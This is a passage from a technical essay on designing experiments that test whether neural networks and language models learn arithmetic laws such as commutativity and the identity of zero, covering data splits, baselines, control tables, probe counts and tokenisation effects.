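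This test is easier than withholding an element represented by a single symbol. The training data left out 66 but included a 6 in the tens place in 60, 61 and 69 and in the ones place in numbers such as 16. When Liu and colleagues withheld everything from 60 to 69, no number with a 6 in the tens place remained, and the networks failed completely. They evidently couldn't learn what a 6 means in the tens place from examples with a 6 in the ones place.

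### Interpolation between nearby sums

A network might also pass the paired split by interpolating, or estimating a missing answer from nearby ones. On Liu and colleagues' mirrored split, 30+30 always has a trained neighbour with the answer 59, either 29+30 or 30+29, and another with the answer 61, so the network could get 60 by averaging the two answers.

Some forms of interpolation don't fit the results. A classifier that blended the labels of the most similar pictures would split its confidence between 59 and 61 and give little to 60, because the labels have no built-in order. Liu and colleagues made a related argument about sums with the answer 10. If a network has never seen 4, 5 or 6 in such a sum, matching by visual similarity should lead it to the answers of other sums that contain those digits.

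A network could instead learn to place the numbers along an internal scale and interpolate between them. This is very hard to rule out with ordinary addition, because the answers rise by one with each step along a row or column and so lie on a plane. Any method that fits a plane through the training sums will fill the gaps correctly, and that plane is the same as addition, at least within the range of the table. The lost carries are evidence that a smooth scale isn't the whole explanation, because such a scale should produce near misses such as 130 or 132 for 66+65, not 121. They suggest that the networks assembled answers from separate digits.

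*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) tests whether a network learns addition the way a general algorithm fills in a simple table. Every row of the addition table is the same list of numbers plus a constant, so the algorithm can reconstruct the table from a small sample. On sums of numbers below 100, the algorithm and a small language model called NanoGPT both became almost perfect after about 1,500 examples. But the algorithm cannot recover sums with a number that never occurs in training, because that number's whole row and column are empty. When 500 of the 1,000 numbers with up to three digits were withheld, a version of NanoGPT that wrote its answers in reverse still got essentially all sums right, including those with the withheld numbers. It must have used a different method, most likely one that relied on the digits the withheld numbers shared with the rest. The same version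 did worse when a digit was withheld, scoring 66% on sums with a 5 in the ones place after training without a 5 there.

Interpolation works less well on modular addition. Answers drop from p−1 to 0 where the table wraps round, so averaging nearby answers gives large errors there. If the numbers are represented by arbitrary symbols instead of digits, the network also has to learn from the sums which numbers are neighbours.

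### When numbers consist of digits

A network could also add multi-digit numbers by looking up a stored result for each column. This requires only 200 stored cases, one for each ordered pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, built a baseline that reconstructs answers from the columns in its training data. Trained on a random 80% of all two-digit sums, the baseline got every held-out sum right.

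On a split that withheld combinations of digits in the ones column, the baseline's score fell from 100% to zero. When Shintani allowed the baseline to reuse a column with the two digits swapped, its score rose to 85%, so most of the withheld combinations had appeared in training in the opposite order. A similar split of the tens column gave 70%. On a third split, which tested long chains of carries, the baseline scored zero with or without swapping.

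An experimenter working with written numbers may need to keep both orders of each digit pair on the same side of the split, as well as both orders of the whole sum. If Liu and colleagues' paired split withheld 34+52 and 52+34, for example, the networks could still have seen the same ones column in 74+12 and the same tens column in 31+56. Recalling memorized column sums and carrying correctly is a valid way to add, and their result is consistent with it. But the result doesn't show that the networks could have added two digits they had never seen together in a column.

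### Designing a test with zero

If the symbols are arbitrary, you can't test the identity law by withholding every sum that contains 0 and checking whether the network returns the other number. When 0 never occurs as an input in training, its symbol is no different to the network from any other unused symbol, so failure doesn't show whether the network has learned the law.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) kept the identity element in training and withheld other elements. They then asked the networks for the sum of the identity and a withheld element, reasoning that someone who understands the identity doesn't need to know anything about the other number. None of the networks could answer reliably. But the networks represented each input as an arbitrary symbol, so they had learned nothing that connected the withheld symbol to the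 matching answer. A network could have learned to copy every number it saw in training and still fail this test. Kvinge and colleagues left open whether their networks had failed to learn the concept or their methods had failed to detect it.

In the same study, accuracy on ordinary held-out sums that contained the identity closely followed overall accuracy throughout training. Testing on these sums avoids the problem of unknown symbols but provides few test cases. In a table for 100 elements, 199 cells have the identity as an operand, and a random split with 80% for training leaves only about 40 of them for the test.

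A better design keeps a few facts about 0 in training and tests the rest. Modulo 113, an experimenter could train on 0+b and b+0 for five nonzero values of b, which uses ten cells, and test the other 214 off-diagonal cells in the row and column for 0. Putting 0+b and b+0 in the same split prevents a network that ignores order from answering 7+0 by looking up a stored answer to 0+7. It also means that the training data include 0 in both positions. Most of the rest of the table should be in training, because a network trained on few sums containing 8 may fail on 0+8 for that reason.

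The experimenter then repeats the training with more facts, for example 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 values of b, and with different choices of b. For a group, one fact about 0 is enough in principle to determine the rest, but a network may need several before its answers reflect this. If accuracy on the untrained sums stays at chance as the number of facts grows, the network is probably storing them one by one. A sharp rise after a few facts means it has generalised from them.

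Such a rise could still come from the shortcut of copying the other input whenever 0 is present. To check for this, the experimenter can hold out pairs containing an ordinary number, say 17, in the same way, leaving equally few in training. Any difference in results between 0 and 17 then cannot come from how often each number appeared in training.

| Explanation | Untrained sums with 0 | Untrained sums with 17 |
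|---|---|---|
| Either kind of lookup | chance | chance |
| Copying when 0 is present, other sums stored | high after a few facts | chance |
| Rule that can place a new symbol from a few facts | high after a few facts | high after a few facts |

For multiplication, the identity to test is 1, and a number such as 17 can again serve as the comparison. The absorbing law for 0 is harder to check this way. A network can learn from very few facts to answer 0 whenever that symbol appears, and the same shortcut would not work for any comparison number, because only 0 is absorbing.

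## Scoring the answers and setting a baseline

The experimenter has to decide what counts as a pass on the held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the network gives the same answer in both orders, whether right or wrong. The two measures can give opposite results, since a network that answers 50 to every sum has perfect agreement but almost no accuracy.

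### The four outcomes for a mirror pair

A network can be tested on 3+8 and 8+3 modulo 113 when neither was in its training data. The right answer to both is 11, and there are four possible outcomes for the pair. The table gives the share of such pairs that should show each outcome under four explanations. "Take the larger number" is an example of a function that is symmetric but wrong.

| Outcome | Example answers | Plain lookup | Order-blind lookup | Take the larger number | Rule |
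|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 11 and 11 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 100% |
| One right | 11 and 50 | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 50 and 50 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 0% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 50 and 72 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these explanations accounts for many pairs in which the network gets exactly one order right. If there are many such pairs, the network may be using heuristics that work in only one order, such as the one for a 4 in second place, or it may be applying the rule with occasional errors.

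Order-blind lookup and a symmetric but wrong function look almost the same in the table, so the experimenter has to examine the wrong answers to tell them apart. A wrong function's errors follow a pattern, unlike guesses, so the experimenter can predict the rest from a few of them. For example, the lost carry turned 66+65 into 121, and a network that drops the same carry in 65+66 will also answer 121.

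If one order of a pair was in training, measuring whether the network gives the same answer to both orders adds almost no information beyond accuracy. The network nearly always gets the trained order right, so the two answers agree almost only when the reversed order is also right. The experimenter should therefore measure agreement on pairs held out in both orders.

### How many disagreements to expect

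Suppose a network gets a share q of held-out sums right, and its success on a+b is independent of its success on b+a. It will then get both orders right for a share q² of unordered pairs, both wrong for (1−q)², and exactly one right for 2q(1−q). An experimenter who counts only the cases where a+b is right and b+a is wrong should expect half as many mismatches, a share of q(1−q).

As an invented example, take 1,000 pairs and a network that is right 90% of the time:

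| | b+a right | b+a wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **a+b right** | 810 | 90 |
| **a+b wrong** | 90 | 10 |

This network breaks commutativity on at least 180 pairs, but that count follows from its 10% error rate and gives no further information about how the network treats order. Under the same independence assumption, a network with 99% accuracy would have about 20 such pairs, and one with 50% accuracy would have 500. A raw count of violations for a small network or a language model therefore means little until we compare it with the number expected from accuracy alone.

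The correlation between success in one order and success in the other is one minus the ratio of observed to expected pairs with exactly one right answer. If the network in the example had only 60 such pairs, the correlation would be 1 − 60/180, or 0.67. A correlation of 0 means that success in one order is unrelated to success in the other, and 1 means that the network always gets both orders right or both wrong.

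This calculation assumes that the network is equally accurate in both orders. If it gets every sum right when the smaller number comes first but only 80% when it comes second, its average accuracy is still 90%, but 200 of every 1,000 pairs will have exactly one right answer. When the accuracies differ, the expected share of such pairs is q₁(1−q₂) + q₂(1−q₁), where q₁ and q₂ are the accuracies for the two orders. The gap between them is already evidence that order affects the network's answers.

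Differences in difficulty also distort the calculation. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pairs are easy and always answered correctly, and the other 200 are right half the time in either order, independently. Accuracy is still 90%, but only 100 pairs will have exactly one right answer. That gives a correlation of 0.44, even though the only connection between the two orders is that hard pairs are hard both ways. One check is to compare 3+8 with 9+2 as well as with 8+3. If success on 3+8 predicts success on both equally well, the swap isn't what links the results.

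### Comparing scores before the network chooses

A network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. The experimenter can compare all the scores for the two input orders to find differences that don't change the network's answer.

The image classifier that lost the carry in 66+65 gave 121 a probability of 55% and 131 a probability of 44%. Suppose it had given 121 a probability of 47% and 131 a probability of 52% for 65+66. The pair would count as a violation because the chosen answer changed, although only eight percentage points had moved. Suppose another network gives 131 a probability of 98% in one order and 40% in the other, with the rest spread thinly over many answers. This pair passes because 131 is still the chosen answer, but at least 58 points have moved. To measure the change, the experimenter adds up the absolute differences in probability over all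 answers and halves the total. Raw scores are less suitable because they can all shift by the same amount without changing the probabilities.

Identical scores in both orders may come from the network's design. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained a network with two layers, which computes

f(a,b) = W φ(Ue_a + Ve_b) + μ

Here f(a,b) is the list of all the scores, and e_a and e_b encode the first and second numbers. U and V hold the parameters for the first and second positions, φ is a fixed function, and W and μ turn the result into scores. If the designer sets U equal to V, swapping the inputs only reverses the order of two terms in a sum, so the scores stay the same even before training. Running the comparison on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the agreement existed before training.

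The scores can also show partial learning. Modulo 113, a network that ranks the answers at random puts the right one in 57th place on average. A network that usually ranks the right answer second or third on held-out pairs is doing better than chance, even though its accuracy may be close to zero.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, made a related comparison with networks that generate 36-pixel black-and-white images. The pixels were divided into groups, and the rule was that every group had to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. They measured the network's error separately on training images, on unseen images that obeyed the rule, and on random images. If a network has learned only the rule, its error should be similar on the first two sets and different on the third. Once it has memorised its training images, its error should be lower on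 those than on unseen valid ones. In one run, the network learned the rule at about step 119,000 and began memorising at about step 492,000, an order that its accuracy at the end of training would not have shown.

### How many probes are enough

Very few probes, or test questions, are needed to rule out guessing. If there are p equally likely answers, the chance of guessing correctly on n probes is (1/p)ⁿ. Two correct guesses in a row would happen once in 12,769 attempts modulo 113, and five in a row once in 3,125 attempts modulo 5. A network that guesses independently for each order of the inputs also has a 1/p chance of passing an agreement probe.

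The chance rate is higher when there are fewer possible answers. In Wang and colleagues' task, a random group of pixels obeys the rule half the time, and a random image with six groups obeys it one time in 64. When their networks generated groups of more than 12 pixels, about half were valid, and chance largely accounted for the valid groups that had not appeared in training. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake the 50% for partial learning of the rule.

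Ruling out a network that is nearly right takes many more probes. A network with 90% accuracy has a 35% chance of passing ten random probes and a 4% chance of passing 30. A network with failure rate r passes n probes with probability (1−r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 40 passes without a failure, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 passes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

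The 3/n limit assumes that the experimenter draws each probe independently from the pairs being tested. The limit still holds if the network's errors are clustered. If 2% of the cells are wrong and all lie in two rows, a random probe still has a 2% chance of hitting one. The assumption fails when the experimenter picks probes in groups. Asking 150 pairs in both orders yields 300 answers, but only 150 separate results if the network ignores order. Similarly, 300 sums that all contain 0, 17 or 40 mostly test how the network handles those three numbers. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of probes in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 probes count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 5.5%.

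The formula for guessing makes a different assumption, that the guesses are independent. A network that always answers 0 will pass every agreement probe and every product with zero, so a thousand of these passes are no better evidence than one.

On a small table, the experimenter can test every held-out pair, which leaves no sampling error for that network. It may still be unclear whether another training run would turn out the same way. Here n is the number of runs, and ten successful runs out of ten are compatible with a failure in as many as 26% of future runs. (For so few runs, 3/n is a little too high.)

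### Control tables

Calculating a baseline on paper requires assuming that a network that stores answers does nothing else. An experimenter can test this assumption by training the same network on tables that lack some or all of the regularities of addition.

The simplest control replaces the correct answers with random ones, so the network can learn the training pairs only by memorizing them. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, used this control with a small transformer that added and multiplied binary numbers from 0 to 127. They trained it on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs. It learned addition in under 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and multiplication in about 250, and it was nearly as accurate on held-out pairs as on training pairs. When they replaced the answers with random strings of the same length, the network took 1,000 epochs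 to get 87.8% of the training answers entirely right, and its accuracy on held-out pairs did not improve.

Maltoni and Ferrara concluded that their network must have found a way to compute answers, because storing them was much harder for it. The difference in speed supports this, but the held-out accuracy is stronger evidence. With three quarters of the table in training, a lookup table that ignores the order of the operands would get only about 75% of the held-out sums right, and their network got almost all of them.

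Learning speed can mislead, because a network may learn arbitrary answers faster than regular ones under some conditions. Liu and Lu mixed wrong answers in with right ones and found that their networks fitted the wrong ones faster at the very start of training. They trained on all the data at once, and suggest that each wrong answer then gets a stronger push because there are fewer wrong answers than right ones. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear when training uses small batches.

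A subtraction table has as much structure as an addition table, but modulo 113, a−b and b−a differ whenever a and b are different. On a mirrored split, a lookup that ignores order would therefore get every reversed pair wrong, while a network that had learned subtraction would get them right. If a network does well on reversed sums but keeps answering b−a with the value of a−b, its success on addition probably comes from ignoring order.

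For some networks, learning addition and learning subtraction are the same task. Since a−b equals a+(−b), subtraction is addition with the second symbol renamed. Liu and Lu's usual network has separate U and V, so each number has its own parameters in each position and the renaming doesn't affect training. Such a network learns subtraction as easily as addition, and nothing built into it makes it treat 8+3 like 3+8. Power and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, needed less data for addition than for subtraction.

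A third control uses a random but symmetric table. The experimenter draws a random answer for each unordered pair and enters it in both cells, so the swap is the only thing a network can learn beyond the training answers. The score on reversed training pairs then shows how well the network can do using the swap alone, and the score on pairs held out in both orders should stay at chance. The training set should include both orders of some pairs so that the data show the symmetry.

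| Table modulo 113 | Order-blind lookup, reversed training pairs | Best possible, reversed training pairs | Best possible, neither order in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Subtraction | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random but symmetric | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and Lu built a partial version of the symmetric control. They took a table for addition and gave some pairs the same wrong answer in both orders. A large enough network with U equal to V could memorise all of these wrong answers, but not ones that differed between the two orders. This confirms that the network's design prevents it from telling the orders apart, but doesn't show whether a network with separate parameters would learn the swap from the data.

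### Planting wrong answers

Wrong answers in the training data can also distinguish order-blind lookup from the rule on reversed pairs, where both normally score 100%. If the training data give 50 as the answer to 3+8, order-blind lookup will answer 50 to 8+3, while a network that adds will answer 11.

An experiment in *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) provides this test almost by accident. Two-layer networks were trained on half the table for modular addition, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. With no measures against memorisation, the networks reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and got close to 100% on held-out pairs. About half of the held-out pairs had their mirror in training, and 35% of those mirrors had a random answer. A lookup that ignored order would have repeated those random answers and could only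 have guessed at pairs with no mirror in training, so it would have scored only about 33% overall. The networks had evidently stored each wrong answer for one order only and answered the reverse by some more general method.

When Doshi and colleagues added weight decay, which keeps the parameters small during training, the networks could no longer memorise the wrong labels. They gave the true sum even for mislabelled training pairs, so training accuracy fell to about 65% while held-out accuracy stayed near 100%. With too many wrong labels or too little data, the networks memorised all the training pairs and did no better than guessing on held-out pairs.

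In intermediate cases, a network may have learned the rule without showing it in its answers. Liu and Lu trained networks on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong. The networks' held-out accuracy was poor, but it became nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's parameters. This method requires knowing beforehand that these networks add using repeating patterns. But the filtering probably didn't create the rule by itself, because the patterns in different parts of each neuron were already aligned as addition requires. On a transformer, a similar filter raised held-out accuracy only from 76.8% to 87.8%.

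### Whether related items succeed together

If a network applies a rule, its answers to the cases the rule covers should tend to be right or wrong together, whereas stored answers can be learned or lost individually. For example, the test design for the identity law includes 214 untrained sums with zero, and average accuracy on them over many training runs might be 50%. If each run has an independent 50% chance of learning each answer, nearly every run will get between 92 and 122 right. If each run either learns to handle zero or doesn't, about half the runs will get nearly all 214 right and the rest almost none.

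The average hides this difference. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, makes the same argument about people with brain damage. Averaging assumes that everyone in a group has the same mental mechanisms, but damage can disrupt those mechanisms in different ways, so he recommends studying patients one at a time.

DRC, a physician, became slow and somewhat inaccurate at sums like 5+7 after a brain haemorrhage. He could still explain what addition is, and he worked out 8+4 by counting up from 8. Elizabeth Warrington, who studied him, concluded that he had trouble retrieving stored facts but still understood the operations. He did well in untimed tests, so his accuracy on them would not have revealed the problem.

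Psychologists often treat problems with 0 or 1 separately, as problems people solve by rule. *Single-digit arithmetic processing*, a study of brain lesions, left them all out for this reason, citing McCloskey and co-authors. On this view, damage to a rule should affect all the products with zero together, while damage to stored facts might affect 6×7 and spare 6×8. The lesion study assumes this distinction and doesn't test it. Research on Alzheimer's disease gives it some support. According to the review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, Allen and colleagues found preserved multiplication facts but impaired retrieval of arithmetic rules, roughly the reverse of DRC's pattern. Other studies in the review found impaired facts, so the disease doesn't have one consistent effect.

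Uniform results don't identify the rule, however, since the copying shortcut would also make all the sums with zero succeed together.

### Practice on 4×7 and speed on 7×4

Rickard et al. (1994), in *On the Cognitive Structure of Basic Arithmetic Skills*, ran a version of the mirrored split on people. They had college students practise problems such as 4×7 over several sessions, then tested them on altered versions. The students already knew how to multiply, so the experiment measured how far the benefit of practice carried over to the altered problems.

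For multiplication, most of the benefit of practice carried over to the reverse order. *Some Tests of an Identical Elements Model of Basic Arithmetic Skills* (Rickard and Bourne, 1996) reports that students in the earlier experiment who had practised 4×7 were only about 80 milliseconds slower on 7×4 than on the practised order. If they had practised the related division problem instead, they were about 350 milliseconds slower and made three times as many errors. Division served as a non-commutative control. Practising 4×_=28 helped little with 7×_=28, even though both problems use the same three numbers.

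In their experiment, Rickard and Bourne added problems students had not practised in any form. Students did no better on a multiplication problem whose division version they had practised than on a new one. Rickard (1998), in *Representation in Skilled Mental Arithmetic*, describes a similar result by Jamie Campbell, in which practice on some products made students slower and less accurate on others. Campbell and Robert later reported that practice did transfer between multiplying and factoring, but according to *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, a replication found no such transfer.

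Rickard and Bourne explain these results by supposing that adults store one fact for both 4×7 and 7×4, but a separate fact for each division problem. They attribute the 80 milliseconds to faster recognition of the familiar order. Their model is order-blind lookup, and it predicts the good transfer they found to the reversed problem and the lack of transfer to new ones.

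## Passing without the rule and failing with it

A network can give the same answer to 3+8 and 8+3 because of its design, training data or training objective, without having learned to add. A network that has learned to add can also give different answers, for example because its input system encodes a number differently depending on whether it comes first or second.

### Symmetry before training

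A network that receives numbers as symbols usually begins by looking up a list of values for each symbol, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other parameters. Like Liu and Lu's network with U equal to V, any network is symmetric from the start if it uses one table of embeddings for both inputs, adds the two embeddings, and passes only the total to its remaining layers. If E_a is the embedding of a, and g stands for the remaining layers, then

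f(a,b) = g(E_a + E_b) = g(E_b + E_a) = f(b,a)

This holds for any embeddings and any g, so agreement stays at 100% whatever answers the network trains on. The network in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) has this design. Its input records how often each number occurs in the sum, but not the order of the numbers.

Sharing an embedding table between the two inputs does not guarantee that a network ignores their order. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) includes two networks with a shared table, one that adds the two embeddings and another that concatenates them. In the second, the first half of the combined vector always comes from the first number, so order can still affect the answer.

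Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, guarantee symmetry by having their network process each pair in both orders and add the two results. Swapping the inputs only swaps the results, which leaves their sum unchanged, so commutativity, as they put it, "need not be learned".

Testing an untrained copy of the network will show whether symmetry is built into its design, provided the experimenter compares the scores and not just the chosen answers. Untrained networks often give the same few answers to most inputs, so some answers will probably agree even without built-in symmetry.

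Another check is to train the same design on subtraction. A symmetric network must give the same answer to a−b and b−a, so modulo 113 it can get at most 50.4% of the table right. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses separate embeddings for the two inputs because it also covers non-commutative operations.

Subtraction can also expose a shortcut that a network has learned. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that language models may arrive at commutativity and the identity law through a trivial choice of embeddings, with no embedding for the operator. A model that ignored the operator would treat 8−3 like 8+3.

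Some designs build in more than commutativity. Sadeghi and colleagues describe xVal, an earlier method that represents each number by multiplying one fixed vector by that number. If a network adds two such embeddings, 3+8 and 4+7 become the same input, so the shift law also holds before training.

Abe, Maehara and Sato (2021), in *Abelian Neural Networks*, go further with a network for continuous quantities. It computes

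f(a,b) = φ⁻¹(φ(a) + φ(b))

where φ is a learned function that can be run backwards. For any such φ, the operation is commutative and associative, and it has an identity element and inverses. Training still has to determine which element is the identity. The operation leaves a unchanged when φ(b) is zero, so f(a,0) = a holds only if training has made φ(0) zero. The experimenter can therefore still test sums with 0, even though the existence of an identity element is guaranteed.

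### The "Block-Operations" study

*Block-Operations* (Dietz and Klakow, 2024) tests a network that favours symmetry without guaranteeing it. Each digit occupies its own block of ten values, and a routing unit outputs weighted averages of the blocks. Dietz and Klakow call softmax, the function that sets the weights, "commutative", and count this as an advantage on addition and multiplication. Swapping the digits can still change the weights, because another part of the network computes them from the blocks in order.

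But the unit can easily learn to weight both digits equally. Dietz and Klakow inspected one successful network and found that it gave each digit a weight of one half. An equal average of 2 and 7 is the same in either order and still shows which two digits went in, so a network can use it to look up the answer regardless of order, without anything more.

In one experiment, Dietz and Klakow trained networks to add and multiply single digits modulo 10. The networks first trained on the whole addition table. Once they reached a set accuracy, Dietz and Klakow restricted the addition examples so that one input was always 0 to 4 and the other always 5 to 9. After 2,000 more training steps, the researchers measured accuracy on the sums left out of the restricted set.

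| Accuracy at the switch | Ordinary network | Routing with averages | Routing that picks one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 12.3% | 25.9% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 35.0% | 43.4% | 39.5% |

The restricted set contains 25 of the 100 cells, and 25 of the other 75 are the same sums in reverse. If a network treats both orders alike, training it on the restricted set also reinforces its answers to the reversed sums, so symmetry alone could preserve a score of 33% on those 75 cells.

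The version that picks a single block can't average the two digits, which is why Dietz and Klakow included it. This version kept about half to three quarters of the routing network's advantage over ordinary networks, depending on the accuracy at the switch. They concluded that routing and the ease of learning commutativity both helped. Scoring the 25 reversed sums separately would measure the effect of commutativity more directly.

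In another experiment, the networks received two pairs of digits and had to add whichever pair a signal indicated. Training covered the whole table for the first pair but only the restricted set for the second. On untrained sums in the second pair, ordinary networks scored 0%, which is worse than guessing. Dietz and Klakow point out that, for any given digit, the answers to the trained and untrained sums don't overlap. If 2 has only been added to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the second pair, the answers have been 7, 8, 9, 0 and 1, and nothing in those examples would lead the network to answer 5 to 2+3.

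The routing networks averaged 20.5%, and 25 of 240 runs reached 100%. Symmetry can't explain a perfect score, because neither 2+3 nor 3+2 was in the second pair's training set. But 2+3 was in the first pair's training set, so a network that sends both pairs through the same part will get everything right even if that part only stores a list of 100 answers. The perfect runs support Dietz and Klakow's claim that their networks can reuse what they have learned, but they aren't evidence that the networks learned addition as a rule.

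### Swapped copies in the training data

Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, added the swapped copy of every training pair to the training data. For addition modulo 97, the average time to generalise then fell from about 27,000 steps to 10,000 with 5,000 training pairs, but rose from about 15,000 to 32,000 with 4,000 pairs. The reported spread of zero suggests that the two figures for 4,000 pairs each come from a single run.

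With 3,000 pairs, neither version generalised fully, but adding the swapped copies raised final accuracy from 33.5% to 53.1%. Without the copies, a network could score about 32% by looking up memorised answers and ignoring the order of the inputs, so the 33.5% can be explained without any addition. Once the copies were added, plain lookup would also score about 32% if the test set still included them. The rest of the 53.1% is better evidence of addition, because even if the network got every swapped copy right, it must also have answered nearly a third of the other held-out pairs correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

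Removing the swapped copies of training examples from the test set fixes this and turns a random split into a paired split. The same applies to zero. If 0+7 is in training, augmentation also supplies 7+0, so an experimenter must hold out both to test either.

An experimenter testing a language model may not know what was in its training data. Developers first train these models on a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, which almost certainly contains both 3+8=11 and 8+3=11, along with many sums involving zero. If the corpus is available, the experimenter can search it. Otherwise, the experimenter can test the model on long random numbers. There are nearly 10²⁴ ordered pairs of 12-digit numbers, so even a corpus of 100 trillion characters could contain only a minute fraction of them. However, the model could still have memorised the sums of the digits in each column.

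### A penalty for disagreement

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A designer can add a term to the loss that grows when the network's outputs for a+b and b+a differ, as Tan and Huang did. This directly trains the network to make the two outputs agree. The term doesn't use the correct answers, so a designer could even apply it to held-out pairs.

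If training penalizes the network for giving different outputs for 3+8 and 8+3, accuracy on reversed training pairs is also no longer a held-out result. The network learns the answer to 3+8 from the training data, and the penalty in effect teaches it the answer to 8+3. The experimenter can retrain the network without the penalty to see how much it contributed.

Other laws can become training targets in the same way. Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether their network gets 1 when it multiplies a number by its inverse, such as 8 by 0.125. It scored 85%, but only 27% when they trained it without the pairs chosen to practise exact cancellation.

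| Source of the symmetry | No longer a held-out test | Still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Shared embeddings, added | Agreement, reversed training pairs | Pairs trained in neither order, zero laws, shift law, associativity |
| Embeddings proportional to the number, added | All of those, plus any sum whose total occurred in training | Sums with an untrained total |
| Network of Abe and colleagues | Agreement, associativity, existence of an identity and inverses | Whether 0 is the identity, shift law, pairs trained in neither order |
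| Swapped copies in training | Reversed training pairs | Pairs trained in neither order, zero laws with both orders held out, shift law, associativity |
| Mirror pairs in a pretraining corpus | Most short sums, including those with zero | All the laws, on long random numbers |
| Penalty for disagreement | Agreement, reversed training pairs | Pairs trained in neither order, zero laws, shift law, associativity |

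### Failures with other causes

**Untrained symbols.** A network may fail on 8+3 because it never learned what the symbol 8 stands for. Park and colleagues trained networks to add three numbers modulo 97 using only 80 of the 97 symbols, and accuracy reached 26%. When they reused embeddings from a network that had learned two-number addition with all the symbols, accuracy rose above 99%. The missing symbols probably weren't the only problem, since a network trained on the same number of examples with all 97 symbols reached only 32%. A tester can check for this kind of failure by supplying a trained embedding, or a few training facts about the symbol, and testing again.

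Sadeghi and colleagues report 85% accuracy on inverses, mainly because their embeddings could hold only a limited number of decimal places. The network failed on all 648 numbers whose multiplication needed more places, typically returning 0.999… instead of 1. It scored 99.8% on the other 3,790. Six networks with room for more places got every case right. An experimenter can check for such a limit by sorting the failures by the length of the numbers.

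Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same number may be split into different tokens depending on the characters around it. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) includes a measure of how often a tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, joins an operator to the number beside it. If the tokeniser reads "+8" as one token, 3+8 becomes "3" and "+8", while 8+3 becomes "8" and "+3". The two sums share no tokens, so the model has to learn separately that "8" and "+8" involve the same number.

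The experimenter should print the tokens for both orders and, if they differ, add spaces or brackets until each number is split the same way in both orders. Such changes can have large effects. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), with eight worked examples in each prompt, putting commas between groups of three digits raised a model's accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8%. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could handle digits split in unfamiliar ways without retraining, so experimenters who control the tokens can also change them directly. Some model families avoid the grouping problem by giving every digit its own token, including the Qwen models, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

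Misaligned digits can also make a model give different answers to a+b and b+a. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Many wrong answers were correct sums of misaligned numbers, and in every model except GPT-5 the error nearly always shifted the first number to the left. A model that makes this error on 555555+123456 adds 5555550 and 123456 and gets 5,679,006. In the reverse order it gets 1,790,115, though it adds the columns correctly both times. Bie and colleagues link misalignment to tokenisation, partly because GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three from the left, was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three.

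A network that has learned the rule can still fail the test if its answers aren't worded in the expected format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that automatic graders often mark correct answers wrong for this reason, which makes models look more sensitive to a question's phrasing than they are. To check for this, the experimenter can ask about known training pairs in the same format. If the network fails on those too, the format is probably the cause.

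A more lenient grader can cause the opposite problem. To score accuracy, Bie and colleagues took the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct when the sum was 1234. This method would be unsuitable for measuring agreement between the two orders, because it pulls both extracted answers towards the same number. A rule that ignores the correct answer, such as taking the last number in the response, avoids this.

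Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model's answers to 3+8 and 8+3 can differ even if the order of the numbers has no effect. The experimenter can make the model always choose the most probable token, or ask 3+8 repeatedly and measure how often the answers differ.

A model may also slip at random while carrying out a correct procedure. Bie and colleagues found that models often carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10, and that these slips looked largely independent. If a model has a 2% chance of slipping on each such column, it will get a sum with ten of them right about 82% of the time. If its slips in the two orders are also independent, it will get exactly one order right for about 30% of pairs. Taking the most common of several answers in each order should remove most of these disagreements.

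A network that has partly learned a rule can still fail the test because its stored answers outweigh the rule, as in Liu and Lu's networks before the researchers filtered the networks' parameters. If no such filter is available, the experimenter can check how highly the network ranks the correct answer on held-out pairs. Longer training may also reveal the rule, but it changes the network, so later success doesn't prove that the rule was already there.

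### Is built-in symmetry knowledge of the law?

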